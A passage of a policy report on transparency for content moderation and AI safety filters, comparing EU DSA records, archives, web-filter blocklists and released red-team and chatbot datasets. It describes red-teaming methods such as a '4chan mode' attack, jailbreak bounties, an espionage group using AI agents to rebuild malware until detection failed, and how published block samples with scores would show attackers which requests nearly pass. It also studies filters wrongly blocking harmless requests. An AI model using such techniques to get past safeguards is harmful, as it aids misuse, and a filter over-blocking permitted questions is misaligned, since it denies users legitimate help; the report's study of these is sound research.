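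Appeals provide some evidence about the opposite mistake, wrongful removals. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes under EU law, overturned over 75% of the decisions it reviewed, according to the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom's *Ireland 2026*. As with Anthropic's bans, though, the share of appeals that succeed isn't the share of all decisions that are wrong.

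However, the number of successful appeals can be used as a minimum. Three researchers at Meta, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that each genuine reversal is a mistake the platform has admitted, whoever appealed and why:

wrongful removals ≥ (1 − *ε*) × reversals

Here *ε* is the share of reversals that weren't admissions of error, such as posts restored as a goodwill gesture or because the user supplied new evidence. In the paper's example, a platform removes a million posts, reverses 47,000 of the removals and has promised an error rate of at most 3%. Even if a third of the reversals weren't admissions of error, the platform would have broken its promise. But a low number of reversals doesn't show that a platform makes few mistakes, because its users may not bother to appeal.

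By the same reasoning, Anthropic's 42,000 reversals in the first half of 2026 mean that at least about 0.4% of its 11.4 million bans were wrong, provided that each reversal corrected a mistaken ban from that period. Outsiders can't calculate a similar minimum for blocked requests because Anthropic offers no formal appeal against a block. If a lab introduced one and committed in advance to a maximum error rate, outsiders could detect some breaches from the total numbers of blocks and reversals, without seeing any user data.

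### The EU's database of decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act requires far more detail than platforms had published voluntarily. When a platform removes a post, restricts its visibility or suspends an account, it must send the user a statement of reasons explaining the decision. Online platforms must also submit a copy to a public database, which opened in September 2023. The database lets people follow decisions "in almost real-time", according to its website (European Commission, *DSA Transparency Database*).

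Each record includes the type of content, the rule it broke, the action taken, and whether software detected the post or made the decision, but not the post itself. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which examined the format and graded 25 real statements, notes that the database has to exclude personal data.

Researchers have used the records to study how platforms moderate. *Trading nuance for scale* analysed 439 million statements from eight platforms and found that they enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically and in the same way across the EU. But the records are often too vague to show why a platform acted. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.58 billion actions from March to October 2024 to see whether eight platforms moderated differently around the European Parliament elections. The researchers found no clear change on most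 of the platforms, and couldn't tell whether the platforms had taken no special measures or had taken measures that didn't show up in the records.

Better records would have let researchers connect more spikes in moderation to events, as Shahi and colleagues did in one exception. In September 2024, LinkedIn removed an unusually large number of comments that it had labelled as election misinformation. The records also showed that users had posted the comments about 45 days earlier, soon after the elections, so the researchers could connect the spike to the vote. For a spike in account suspensions on TikTok, they found only a generic label. On average, platforms put about 41% of their decisions in a catch-all category called "scope of platform service", almost the same share as when the database opened.

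Some records are plainly wrong. On one day, TikTok submitted over 12,000 statements that dated the moderation earlier than the post. X claimed to detect and judge 99% of its cases manually, yet reported no delay in any of them. An early audit, *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), had already found X to be the least consistent platform. An extended version of the election study, *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the original concerns persisted a year after the launch.

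The Commission then tried to standardise the reports that platforms publish alongside the database. Since July 2025, platforms have had to use common templates that include the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated systems. Wei and colleagues had recommended similar measures when the law left "accuracy" undefined. The largest platforms must also break the figures down by official EU language. A similar breakdown for an AI filter would help people check it for language bias.

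*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first standardised reports with 630 million database records from the second half of 2025. The last two columns of this table count actions that platforms took under their own rules without an outside legal notice, and the two counts should be roughly equal.

| Platform | Precision | Recall | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
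|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96.0% | 52.0% | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 98.0% | 87.0% | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| Snapchat | 94.0% | 95.0% | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 86.4% | 0.15% | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |

YouTube listed over 170 times as many actions in its own report as in the database. Snapchat listed about 1.76 million actions resulting from public notices in the database, but only 2,961 in its report. Different ways of counting may explain some of these gaps, but an outsider can't tell which figure is right.

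The performance figures are just as hard to interpret. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy but only 0.15% recall. Together, these imply that about 1.1% of the items broke the rules and YouTube's systems missed nearly all of them. That could be true, or YouTube could have calculated recall in an unusual way. For ads, it reported 99.96% recall. Trujillo and colleagues also found that only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest reported by neither language nor country.

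Even accurate figures don't show what the mistakes were. If Facebook's 96% precision applied to all 172 million actions in its report, about 7 million of them would be mistakes. The database omits the posts themselves, so the public can't check whether Facebook's labellers were too generous, whether the mistakes fell mainly on one group, or whether they were close calls or obvious errors. Shahi and colleagues consider this omission necessary for privacy, but say it makes the nature and context of the moderated posts impossible to assess.

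An AI lab could publish a similar log, with the time, language, category and action for every block. Outsiders could then see whether cybersecurity blocks rose after an update, or whether biology blocks were more common in one language. They couldn't calculate precision, the share of blocks that were correct, because the log wouldn't include the blocked prompts. Anthropic already publishes reports under the EU rules, but these don't include the blocked prompts either.

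### Access for researchers

The Digital Services Act has a separate route for data too sensitive to publish. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) lists moderation records and logs of what users saw among the data that researchers could request. For data that is already public, researchers apply directly to the company under Article 40(12).

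A national regulator decides which researchers can access platforms' non-public data. Most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the decision usually falls to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* sets out the conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also show that the request is necessary and proportionate, and publish their results free of charge.

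Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi, who work at Dutch universities, applied on the day the portal opened in October 2025. They wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including TikTok's internal moderation guidelines and posts that users had reported. They were refused in February 2026 on five of seven grounds, as they describe in *If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026). They hadn't proved that they were researchers, because their documents weren't in a language the Irish regulator accepts.

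Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and defend the strict conditions because the data can be so sensitive. They advise future applicants to treat a request as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. They also warn that contracts may bar researchers from sharing the data, which would make it hard for other scientists to check their results.

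In September 2026, more than ten months after the portal opened, regulators had not approved any request for non-public data, according to Bruns's notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Early applications are bound to be slow, and some may still succeed, but so far the system has produced no evidence about whether platforms remove the right posts.

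Researchers have needed lawsuits and regulatory pressure to get access to platforms' public data. Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* describes a ruling that researchers have an enforceable right to such data and can sue in their own country. In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to meet its duties on transparency and researcher access and gave it six months to carry out the plan, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). The Commission can back its demands with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, as Peers explains in *Digital Services Act* (2026).

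In August 2026 the Commission brought ChatGPT under these rules by designating it as a very large online search engine, and gave OpenAI four months to comply with the extra duties, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). Researchers may therefore soon be able to request some of ChatGPT's non-public data too.

### Archives that include the disputed material

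Lumen, an archive that began in 2001 as Chilling Effects, collects requests to remove material from the internet. Most are copyright notices that Google received and passed on. A notice usually names the sender and gives the addresses of the disputed web pages, so researchers can often look at the pages and judge whether the request was justified.

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, examined a random sample of about 1,800 takedown requests from the more than 108 million that the archive had received over six months. Nearly 30% raised questions about their validity. About 4% targeted pages that clearly didn't match the copyrighted work, which implies roughly 4.5 million such requests in the full set. A count of removals could not have shown these problems, because finding them and estimating their number required a random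 sample, the disputed material and the total number of requests.

The archive also exposed fraud. In 2022 Shreya Tewari, a researcher at Lumen, described more than 30,000 notices that seemed to come from an organised campaign against critical news stories. The senders copied a story to another website, backdated the copy, and then claimed that the original infringed their copyright. The pattern was visible only because the archive contained individual notices that someone could compare.

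Copyright holders objected that Lumen was a directory of pirated material. They had a point, since its notices listed web addresses, and removing a link from Google's search results doesn't take the page offline. In 2015 the archive stopped search engines from listing its pages, and it later hid the full addresses from casual visitors. These restrictions make bulk misuse harder, but anyone can still request one full notice by giving an email address, and researchers can apply for wider access.

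Twitter released its own archive in October 2018. It contained more than 10 million posts from accounts it had linked to influence operations, most of them run by Russia's Internet Research Agency. Twitter used codes in place of names for accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers and gave the real names only to approved researchers. By the end of 2021 it had released over 200 million posts from campaigns in 17 countries.

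Outsiders found things that Twitter hadn't reported. In 2019, Twitter published accounts that China had used against protesters in Hong Kong. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute found that many of them had attacked the exiled businessman Guo Wengui two years earlier. But researchers couldn't check most of Twitter's attributions because the company withheld the technical evidence. Twitter later admitted that 228 accounts in its first release had no proven link to Russia and reassigned them to Venezuela. With a mistake like this, Twitter could publicly accuse a genuine user of working for a foreign government.

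The archive could not show which campaigns Twitter had missed. In late 2021, Twitter announced that it would end the public releases and share data with a group of vetted researchers instead. That programme stalled after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. Because Twitter had published everything voluntarily, researchers had no right to more data when the new owner lost interest.

Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, publishes far fewer cases but explains each one at length. By the end of 2021, it had received more than a million appeals and issued 20 full decisions, 14 of which overturned Meta's. Because the board chooses difficult and important cases, this 70% overturn rate provides almost no information about Meta's overall error rate.

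A single case can still lead to a repair. One of the board's first decisions, in January 2021, concerned a Brazilian woman's photographs about breast cancer symptoms. Instagram's software had removed them because they showed nipples, although the rules allowed this for health awareness. The software had missed the Portuguese words for "breast cancer" in the image. The board recommended better detection of text in images, and Meta made changes. Over about a month in 2023, those changes sent thousands of posts to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically. The board describes the post and the reasoning without having to name the user, so this is a third-level disclosure. A lab could describe blocked medical questions in the same way, though readers would have to trust whoever chose the cases.

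Wikipedia's edit filter is the closest of these examples to a safety filter, because it stops some edits before they appear. Volunteers write its rules, and a public log records each time an edit triggers one. For most rules, anyone can read the rule and the edits it caught. People who think the filter made a mistake can report it on a public page.

Wikipedia's volunteers hide some rules, mainly those aimed at persistent vandals who would read them and adapt. The public log still shows that a hidden rule was triggered, but only trusted editors can see the rule and the text. Authorised volunteers can also hide log entries that contain private information. Wikipedia therefore decides what to publish rule by rule. An AI lab could similarly publish more blocks from a filter for everyday health questions than from one for nerve agents. The stakes are very different, though, because any reader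 can restore a page damaged by someone who got around Wikipedia's filter, while a lab can't take back a dangerous answer once the user has it.

### Web filters and their secret lists

In the 1990s companies began selling software that blocked pornography and other material in homes, schools and libraries. The software checked web addresses against a list, which the makers usually encrypted because they considered it a trade secret. Parents and librarians could see which categories were blocked but not which sites. Users of AI models are in roughly the same position today.

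Outsiders first tested web filters by checking which addresses they blocked. In 2000 the campaign group Peacefire ran 1,000 .com addresses through several filters and reviewed the blocked ones. It judged about four in five blocks by Cyber Patrol and SurfWatch to be mistakes, although each had blocked only a few dozen of the addresses at most. Benjamin Edelman, a researcher at Harvard, later found 6,777 web pages that he thought at least one of four filters had wrongly blocked. He served as an expert for the American Civil Liberties Union in its case against a law that made federally funded libraries install filters. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2003, partly because adults could ask a librarian to unblock a site.

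The most useful study measured both kinds of error. Caroline Richardson and colleagues tested seven filters on about 3,000 health sites and 500 pornographic sites for the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2002. On average, the results were:

| Setting | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

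The strictest settings blocked 17 times as many health sites but only four percentage points more pornography. Outsiders would need this kind of evidence to decide whether an AI lab's safety margin is too wide, and the researchers got it without seeing any of the block lists.

Other researchers wanted to read the lists themselves. In March 2000 Eddy Jansson and Matthew Skala published a program that decrypted Cyber Patrol's blocklist, along with a description of its contents. Mattel, which then owned Cyber Patrol, sued them, and they settled. US copyright law had also started to prohibit breaking digital locks, including the encryption on blocklists.

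The law allows the Librarian of Congress to grant exemptions every three years. One of the first two, granted in October 2000, let people break the encryption on filtering software's lists of blocked websites. The Librarian renewed it in 2003 after testimony from Seth Finkelstein, a programmer who had decrypted several lists. The renewed exemption excluded antivirus and anti-spam products, whose lists attackers could have used to evade them, so regulators were already distinguishing between filters by the harm that disclosure could do.

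The exemption allowed researchers to break the encryption but not to share the tools for doing so, and it didn't protect them from other legal claims. When Edelman asked a court in 2002 to confirm that he could examine the filter company N2H2's block list despite the company's licence terms, the judge dismissed the case. The exemption lapsed in 2006 because its supporters relied on old evidence and didn't show that anyone still needed it. Researchers who want lasting access to AI filters may have to keep proving that they use it.

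In March 2009 WikiLeaks published a list of about 2,400 web pages, which it said was the Australian communications regulator's secret list of prohibited sites. The government was planning to make internet providers block such sites for everyone. Stephen Conroy, the minister responsible, said the list wasn't genuine because it was about twice as long as the regulator's own. He accepted that a shorter version leaked days later looked closer to the regulator's list.

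About half of the sites on the first list had nothing to do with child abuse, including poker sites, Wikipedia entries, a tour operator and a dentist in Queensland. Conroy said criminals had once hacked the dentist's site, which would explain why it was added but not why it remained. The public had no way to find such mistakes before the leak, and the owners might not have known their sites were listed. The leak added to years of opposition to mandatory filtering, and the government abandoned it on that scale in 2012.

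The leak also did harm, because the rest of the list gave anyone the addresses of child abuse material, much of which was probably still online. A random sample of 100 entries, checked by people with legal permission to view them, would have shown that many of the sites didn't belong on the list, and wouldn't have given the public the addresses of the abuse material.

### Why prompts are different

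Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers can see some harmful posts on social media because many are public, but that with AI they are "completely in the dark". This difference makes publication more valuable for AI, since outsiders have fewer other ways to learn what people ask, but also more intrusive.

The people affected by these archives had usually published something or made a formal demand. Lumen's notices come mostly from companies and concern public web pages. The blocklists named websites, and Wikipedia's editors know that their edits are public. But someone who asks Claude about a lump in their breast has published nothing and may have told nobody else. Even Twitter, which believed it was exposing fake accounts, hid the names of the smaller ones. The EU left the posts themselves out of its database, although many had been public.

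AI filters are also harder than web filters to test with outside material. Richardson and colleagues used a search engine to find health sites like those teenagers would visit, then checked whether each web filter blocked them. Researchers have no comparable way to search everyone's prompts.

A published prompt is less directly dangerous than an entry on Australia's blacklist, because it is only a question that the model didn't answer, whereas the address of a banned website leads straight to the material. If a filter cut off an answer halfway, though, the record may contain part of the dangerous information, which is a reason to treat outputs separately from prompts.

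## Earlier releases of red-team prompts and flagged conversations

Labs and universities have published millions of conversations with chatbots, including many harmful prompts and the answers they got. Anthropic paid people to write the prompts in its release, OpenAI used web pages and machine-written text, and university researchers ran free chatbots and published what people typed. None of these collections is a random sample of what a lab's filter blocked. The conversations from the free chatbots revealed the most about filter errors because they include messages that the filters missed.

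### Anthropic's red-team conversations

In August 2022 Anthropic released 38,961 conversations in which people had tried to make its models misbehave. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) explains how Anthropic collected the conversations and why it published them.

Anthropic hired 324 people in the United States through two freelance-work websites and asked them to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The workers chose their own topics. At each turn the assistant offered two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic used the workers' choices to train a model that scores how harmless a reply is, and used those scores to make its assistants safer.

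The published records are unusually complete. Each contains the full transcript, the worker's plan and rating, the automatic harmlessness score, the type and size of the model, and a code number for the worker. Anyone can see which attacks worked on which models.

Ganguli and colleagues listed reasons for and against releasing their red-team data. In favour of release, they argued that openness about red-teaming helps everyone fix safety problems sooner, and that others could use the data to build filters or automate attacks for testing. Researchers had already made good use of a smaller collection, Bot Adversarial Dialogues. Few could afford to repeat the work, since paying the workers alone had cost at least $60,000 and the full cost was at least ten times that.

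They gave five reasons against:

- someone could use the data to train a harmful model;
- attackers could learn about unknown weaknesses in systems already in use;
- people could publicise the worst examples and embarrass Anthropic;
- the material could upset readers;
- the software for removing personal data could miss some of it.

Bad publicity harms Anthropic but not necessarily the public, so a lab that decides alone whether to publish may give it too much weight. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that most organisations have strong incentives not to share such findings.

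The team read a sample of the data and consulted academics and representatives of three companies that had deployed language models, who generally favoured release. It concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the harm, but called this a subjective judgment. It also regretted deciding "in a vacuum" and wanted a neutral forum for such questions. A lab deciding today whether to publish blocked requests would face much the same problem.

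Anthropic published the harmlessness scores but withheld the classifier that produced them. It also searched for addresses, phone numbers, identity numbers and similar details, and removed every match. One group of 916 attacks had tried to extract personal information. The model had invented some of the details it gave, but the team couldn't verify all of them, so it removed them to be safe. The workers knew that Anthropic might publish their transcripts without their names, and it had warned them not to include personal information. Ordinary Claude users have had no such warning.

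Others used the data to build filters, as Anthropic had hoped. Meta used some of the workers' prompts to train Llama Guard, a safety filter it released in 2023. In a memo, Anthropic used the data to compare types of attack and reported that workers rated their attempts to get misinformation as more successful than those about digital piracy.

### Why red-team prompts don't represent ordinary blocks

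Testers write red-team prompts to break a system, so nearly all of these prompts have a harmful aim. A filter that blocked every one would appear to have almost perfect precision. In the hypothetical day of traffic described earlier, almost 98% of the blocks were mistakes, and a red-team collection would contain hardly any requests like those wrongly blocked, such as a user asking for help interpreting their own blood test.

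The collection doesn't show how common different kinds of attack are, either. About 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80% of the conversations. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused a template that asked for insulting terms for one group after another. Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks that asked for malicious code, although the models could write some Python. The collection therefore lacks the kind of requests that Fable 5's cybersecurity filter blocks.

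Anthropic's own staff found successful attacks that the workers hadn't tried, such as telling the model to enter "4chan mode", named after an internet forum known for offensive posts. So even when used to test what a filter misses, the collection covers only the attacks these workers thought of.

The labels are uncertain too. Three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the attacks. When the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, agreement between the reviewers and the original attacker was only 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement.

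### OpenAI's moderation test set

OpenAI released a much smaller collection in the same month. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the filter behind OpenAI's moderation service, which developers can use to check text for harmful content. With the paper, OpenAI published 1,680 passages labelled for sexual content, hate, violence, harassment, self-harm and three subcategories of more severe content. Anyone can download and reuse the passages, which are listed as *Evaluation dataset for the paper "A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection"* (OpenAI, 2022).

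The passages come from public web pages and from language models. OpenAI had a second test set taken from its customers' traffic, but withheld it "for privacy and legal reasons".

The paper contains good evidence that the kind of text that gets published is a poor substitute for real traffic. The researchers trained one version of the filter on about 90,000 public examples and 69,000 synthetic ones, and another on the same material plus 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic, then tested both on real traffic. The scores below combine precision and the share of harmful text caught, averaged over many thresholds. A perfect score is 1.

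| Category | Without real traffic in training | With real traffic in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Hate | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Violence | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Self-harm | 0.09 | 0.62 |

More examples may explain some of this improvement, but the filter trained without real traffic was almost useless at detecting self-harm. Outsiders who test a lab's filter only on public text could badly misjudge how it performs on customers' requests.

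Markov and colleagues published useful information about real traffic and the filter's mistakes without releasing anyone's messages. In a random sample of traffic, 3.4% of texts received at least one harmful label. An early version of the filter confidently classified the phrase "black women." as hateful. This short phrase was enough to show the bias without revealing anything about any user.

OpenAI still uses the 2022 set. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a score of 82.9% for both of these filters. The score is called F1 and combines precision (*P*) with the share of harmful items caught (*R*):

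F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An old public test makes it easier to compare new filters with earlier ones, but developers may have trained their models on the answers by now. OpenAI also had to adapt one of its policies for the test because its rules had changed since 2022. The test has no category for cyberattacks or biological weapons, so it can't evaluate the filters that cause most of the complaints about Fable 5.

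OpenAI still keeps its tests on real traffic private. Its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) says the company trained and tested this newer moderation filter on public and production data, but it reports results only for the public data.

### Real conversations with moderation labels

University researchers couldn't get conversations from the labs, so they offered free chatbots and collected their own. They got consent and removed personal data in three different ways.

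- **ToxicChat.** Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, took a random sample of first messages from a demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot. The website's notice reserved the right to distribute what users wrote. The researchers removed personal data by hand and labelled the messages themselves, so that no outside workers would see any details they had missed.
- **LMSYS-Chat-1M.** Visitors to the Vicuna demonstration and a related website had to accept terms of use that allowed publication. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, tried to remove every conversation that contained personal data, but deliberately kept the unsafe ones for safety research.
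- **WildChat.** Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, asked twice. Users of their free version of ChatGPT first accepted an agreement and then confirmed, in a separate message, that the researchers could publish their data. Software removed names, phone numbers and other details in ten languages.

WildChat's second question about consent is better evidence that a user agreed than a clause in the terms of use, which many people never read. But that user might then paste in details about a colleague who hasn't agreed.

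ToxicChat produced the clearest result about filter errors. The researchers judged 7.1% of its 10,166 messages toxic. Of the messages that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged, 84.3% were toxic, but the filter caught only 11.7% of all the toxic messages. Someone who examined only the flagged messages would have thought the filter worked well. The miss rate depends on the researchers' definition of "toxic", which differs from OpenAI's.

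The release also led directly to a better filter. Lin and colleagues trained a small classifier on half of the messages and tested it on the other half. It caught 68.7% of the toxic messages, and 75.9% of the messages it flagged were toxic. In its 2025 report, OpenAI gave F1 scores of about 80% on ToxicChat for its new filters, compared with 20.6% for the moderation filter in 2023. But ToxicChat had been public for two years by then, so the newer models may have been trained on it.

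Zheng and colleagues also found harmful conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M that OpenAI's filter had missed. They made a test from 110 messages, most of them toxic, that had passed one version of the filter. The next version scored 0.36 on the test, while GPT-4 scored 0.71 when given OpenAI's category definitions. Because they chose messages that the filter had missed, the low score doesn't show how often the filter fails.

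For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues ran two filters on every message. OpenAI's flagged 6.05% of users' messages and a free alternative, Detoxify, flagged 8.12%. Only 3.73% were flagged by both, and 10.46% by at least one. The researchers checked some messages that only one filter had flagged and found most were toxic. If nearly all the flags were right, OpenAI's filter missed at least two in five toxic messages. A lab could run a second filter on the requests it allows and publish the share that the second filter flags, without releasing any text.

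The share of harmful messages depends heavily on where the conversations come from. OpenAI's filter flagged about 3% of messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M and twice that share in WildChat, where nearly nine in ten flagged messages were sexual. Zhao and colleagues, who collected WildChat, suspect that people used their chatbot for things they would avoid on a service with accounts. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations that users had shared through public links, reports a rate of 2.9%. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models and tend to begin with adversarial or explicit prompts. These collections are much closer to ordinary use than paid red-teaming is, but they don't show what a lab's own customers ask.

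Access to the most useful material has become stricter. WildChat's 2025 update has an open version and a restricted one. According to *WildChat-4.8M* (2025), the open version leaves out 1,543,476 conversations that one of the two filters flagged, nearly a third of the total. These include the harmless conversations flagged by mistake, which researchers need to study over-blocking. Applicants for the full version have to explain in detail why they need toxic data, and "for research purposes" is too vague, according to *WildChat-4.8M-Full* (2025). Even the full version excludes about 61,000 conversations that OpenAI's filter flagged as sexual content involving minors. People can also ask to have their own conversations deleted.

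Outsiders have also begun collecting conversations without running a chatbot. *sharetrawl* (2026) contains 244,484 conversations that people had with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and other assistants and chose to publish through share links. They probably didn't expect to end up in a dataset, and the maintainers remove conversations on request. An inexpensive AI model screened the conversations for harm, and a stronger one judged the ones it flagged. The maintainers also gave the stronger model 2,000 conversations that the first had screened out as harmless, and it flagged one. If the stronger model judged correctly, that suggests there are about 76 harmful conversations among the 151,783 screened out, and probably no more than 429.

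The main releases compare as follows:

| Release | Source | Size | Content | Removed | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | paid testers | 38,961 conversations | attacks on Anthropic's models, with answers | likely personal data | open |
| Markov and colleagues | web pages and language models | 1,680 passages | labelled harmful and harmless text | all customer traffic | open |
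| Lin and colleagues | users of a free chatbot | 10,166 first messages | labelled toxic and harmless messages | personal data, non-English messages | request form |
| Zheng and colleagues | users of 25 models on free websites | 1 million conversations | full chats with OpenAI's flags | conversations with personal data | public |
| *WildChat-4.8M* | users of a free ChatGPT service | 3.2 million conversations | full chats that neither filter flagged | personal data, flagged conversations | open |
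| *WildChat-4.8M-Full* | the same service | 4.7 million conversations | full chats with flags from two filters | personal data, sexual content flagged as involving minors | detailed justification |
| *sharetrawl* | publicly shared links | 244,484 conversations | full chats with AI-generated harm labels | child-safety material | approval by hand |

### What labs publish now

Labs now mostly publish scores, summaries and a few chosen examples. In its 2023 GPT-4 system card, OpenAI printed some harmful prompts along with the answers an early version of the model gave. OpenAI used a leukaemia drug as a harmless stand-in to show how the model could help someone find and buy a dangerous chemical. In the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that early versions of the model had answered questions about planning terrorist attacks. It listed what the answers covered, including explosives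 and weak points at sports venues, but left out the details.

Examples like these explain a risk well without giving instructions, but a reader can't tell whether the behaviour occurred once or a thousand times.

OpenAI has published some test scores without the conversations behind them. It tested gpt-oss-safeguard-120b as a chatbot, a use it doesn't recommend, on conversations that resemble its real traffic. About 79% of the answers to requests about violent crime passed, so roughly a fifth were unsafe. Without the conversations, readers can't judge whether the failures were serious or whether the test was fair.

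Threat reports describe real misuse, but usually in the lab's own words. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a long account of an espionage group that it links to Russia. The group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware, then rebuilt it until the products no longer could. Anthropic names the malware and describes the targets, which helps security teams look for the attackers. But the account includes none of the group's prompts, so researchers can't use it to learn why the safeguards didn't stop the requests.

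Reward programmes reveal even less. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards, but participants had to keep every prompt, answer and finding confidential. Confidentiality gives the lab time to repair a weakness before others can use it. But if the findings stay private afterwards, outsiders can't check whether the repair worked or whether it made the filter block more harmless requests.

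In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues predicted that red-teaming would uncover worse material as models became more capable. That is a good reason to publish fewer dangerous answers now, but a much weaker reason to withhold harmless requests that a filter blocked by mistake.

### Whether the releases have caused harm

None of the papers and dataset pages discussed here links any of these releases to harm. This is only weak evidence that the releases were safe, because none of these sources was designed to look for harm, and harm would be hard to trace. For example, someone who trained a harmful model on Anthropic's transcripts would have no reason to say so.

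The nearest example is GPT-4chan, a model that an independent developer trained in June 2022 on posts from one of 4chan's most toxic boards and later made available to use. Ganguli and colleagues mentioned it as proof that one person could fairly easily build a harmful model from public data. It also suggests that nobody needed Anthropic's transcripts to do so.

Zhao and colleagues found that many jailbreak prompts in WildChat were exact copies of ones already circulating online. They printed one in full and offered six others only to people who needed them for safety research, but this restriction probably gave little protection.

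A sample of what a current biology or cybersecurity filter blocks could be more dangerous than any of these collections. Most of the flagged messages in WildChat were sexual, and Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure whether their testers had the expertise to judge answers about topics such as bomb-making. Fable 5's users include working biologists and professional attackers, and some of their prompts may contain more technical knowledge than the earlier ones.

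## What published samples would give to people who want to misuse a model

A published sample of blocked requests could help attackers in three ways. It could contain dangerous answers, give attackers ideas from other people's requests, and reveal the boundary between blocked and allowed requests. A lab can avoid most of the danger from answers by leaving them out. The boundary is much harder to hide, because auditors need to see it too. How much revealing it matters depends on what attackers can already find out for themselves and on how much harm a single missed request could do.

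### Answers, ideas and the line

The dangerous answers in a published sample are the ones the filter cut off midway. If someone asked how to make a nerve agent, the first half of the answer might already include a useful step. If labs left the answers out, auditors couldn't tell what an output classifier had reacted to, but they could still judge most of the requests.

Prompts are usually less dangerous, because people who ask how to do something generally don't know how. But a biologist may describe an unpublished technique, or a programmer may paste in code with a security flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, from a public report of the flaw or from the patch that fixes it. A published prompt could help them in the same way. Prompts can also contain jailbreaks, although any jailbreak in a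 blocked prompt has failed at least once. Many of the jailbreaks in earlier releases were already circulating online.

A single blocked request reveals very little about what separates blocked requests from allowed ones, but thousands would show roughly which subjects and wordings trigger the filter, so an attacker would waste fewer attempts.

| Level of disclosure | Dangerous answers | Ideas in prompts | Where the line is |
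|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of categories | none | very few | a rough outline |
| Counts and rates | none | none | almost nothing |
| Invented or paraphrased examples | none, unless the lab adds answers | few, since the lab picks them | a few points on the blocked side |
| Real samples for vetted outsiders | only if someone leaks them | only if someone leaks them | only if someone leaks it |
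| Real samples in public | any partial answers that the lab includes | everything in the sampled prompts | many points, and more detail if the lab adds scores |

The subject a filter covers matters at least as much as the level of disclosure. Learning how to get a swear word past a profanity filter does little harm. Security is more serious, but the danger from a particular software flaw fades as people install the fix. There is no such fix for knowledge of how to make a biological virus spread more easily. Publishing a thousand blocked samples from a profanity filter would therefore be fairly safe, while a thousand from a biology filter could include one that does lasting damage, even if nearly all the rest were homework and medical questions.

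### What attackers can already see

Anyone with an account can send Fable 5 a request and see whether the filter blocks it. Developers also see which classifier blocked it, as Anthropic's billing guide explains. Outsiders have already learned a good deal about filters from their responses alone. A published sample would therefore make it easier to study which requests the filter blocks, but it wouldn't reveal anything that people couldn't discover without it.

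In some ways, an attacker learns more from sending their own requests than from reading a sample, because they can ask about exactly what they want. Only about 23 of the 1,000 blocked requests in the hypothetical sample described earlier would be harmful, and those could be on any subject. But sending requests costs money and leaves a record, and Anthropic searches stored prompts for suspicious patterns and bans accounts. Someone who downloads a sample gets it for free, without risking an account, and sees requests from many other people, including kinds they wouldn't have thought to try.

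Scores would be the most useful part of a published sample for attackers. Users who get a block notice learn that their request scored over the threshold, but not by how much. A sample with scores would show which blocked requests came closest to getting through. Scores are also the most useful field for auditors testing whether a filter is biased against a language, because they need those same requests.

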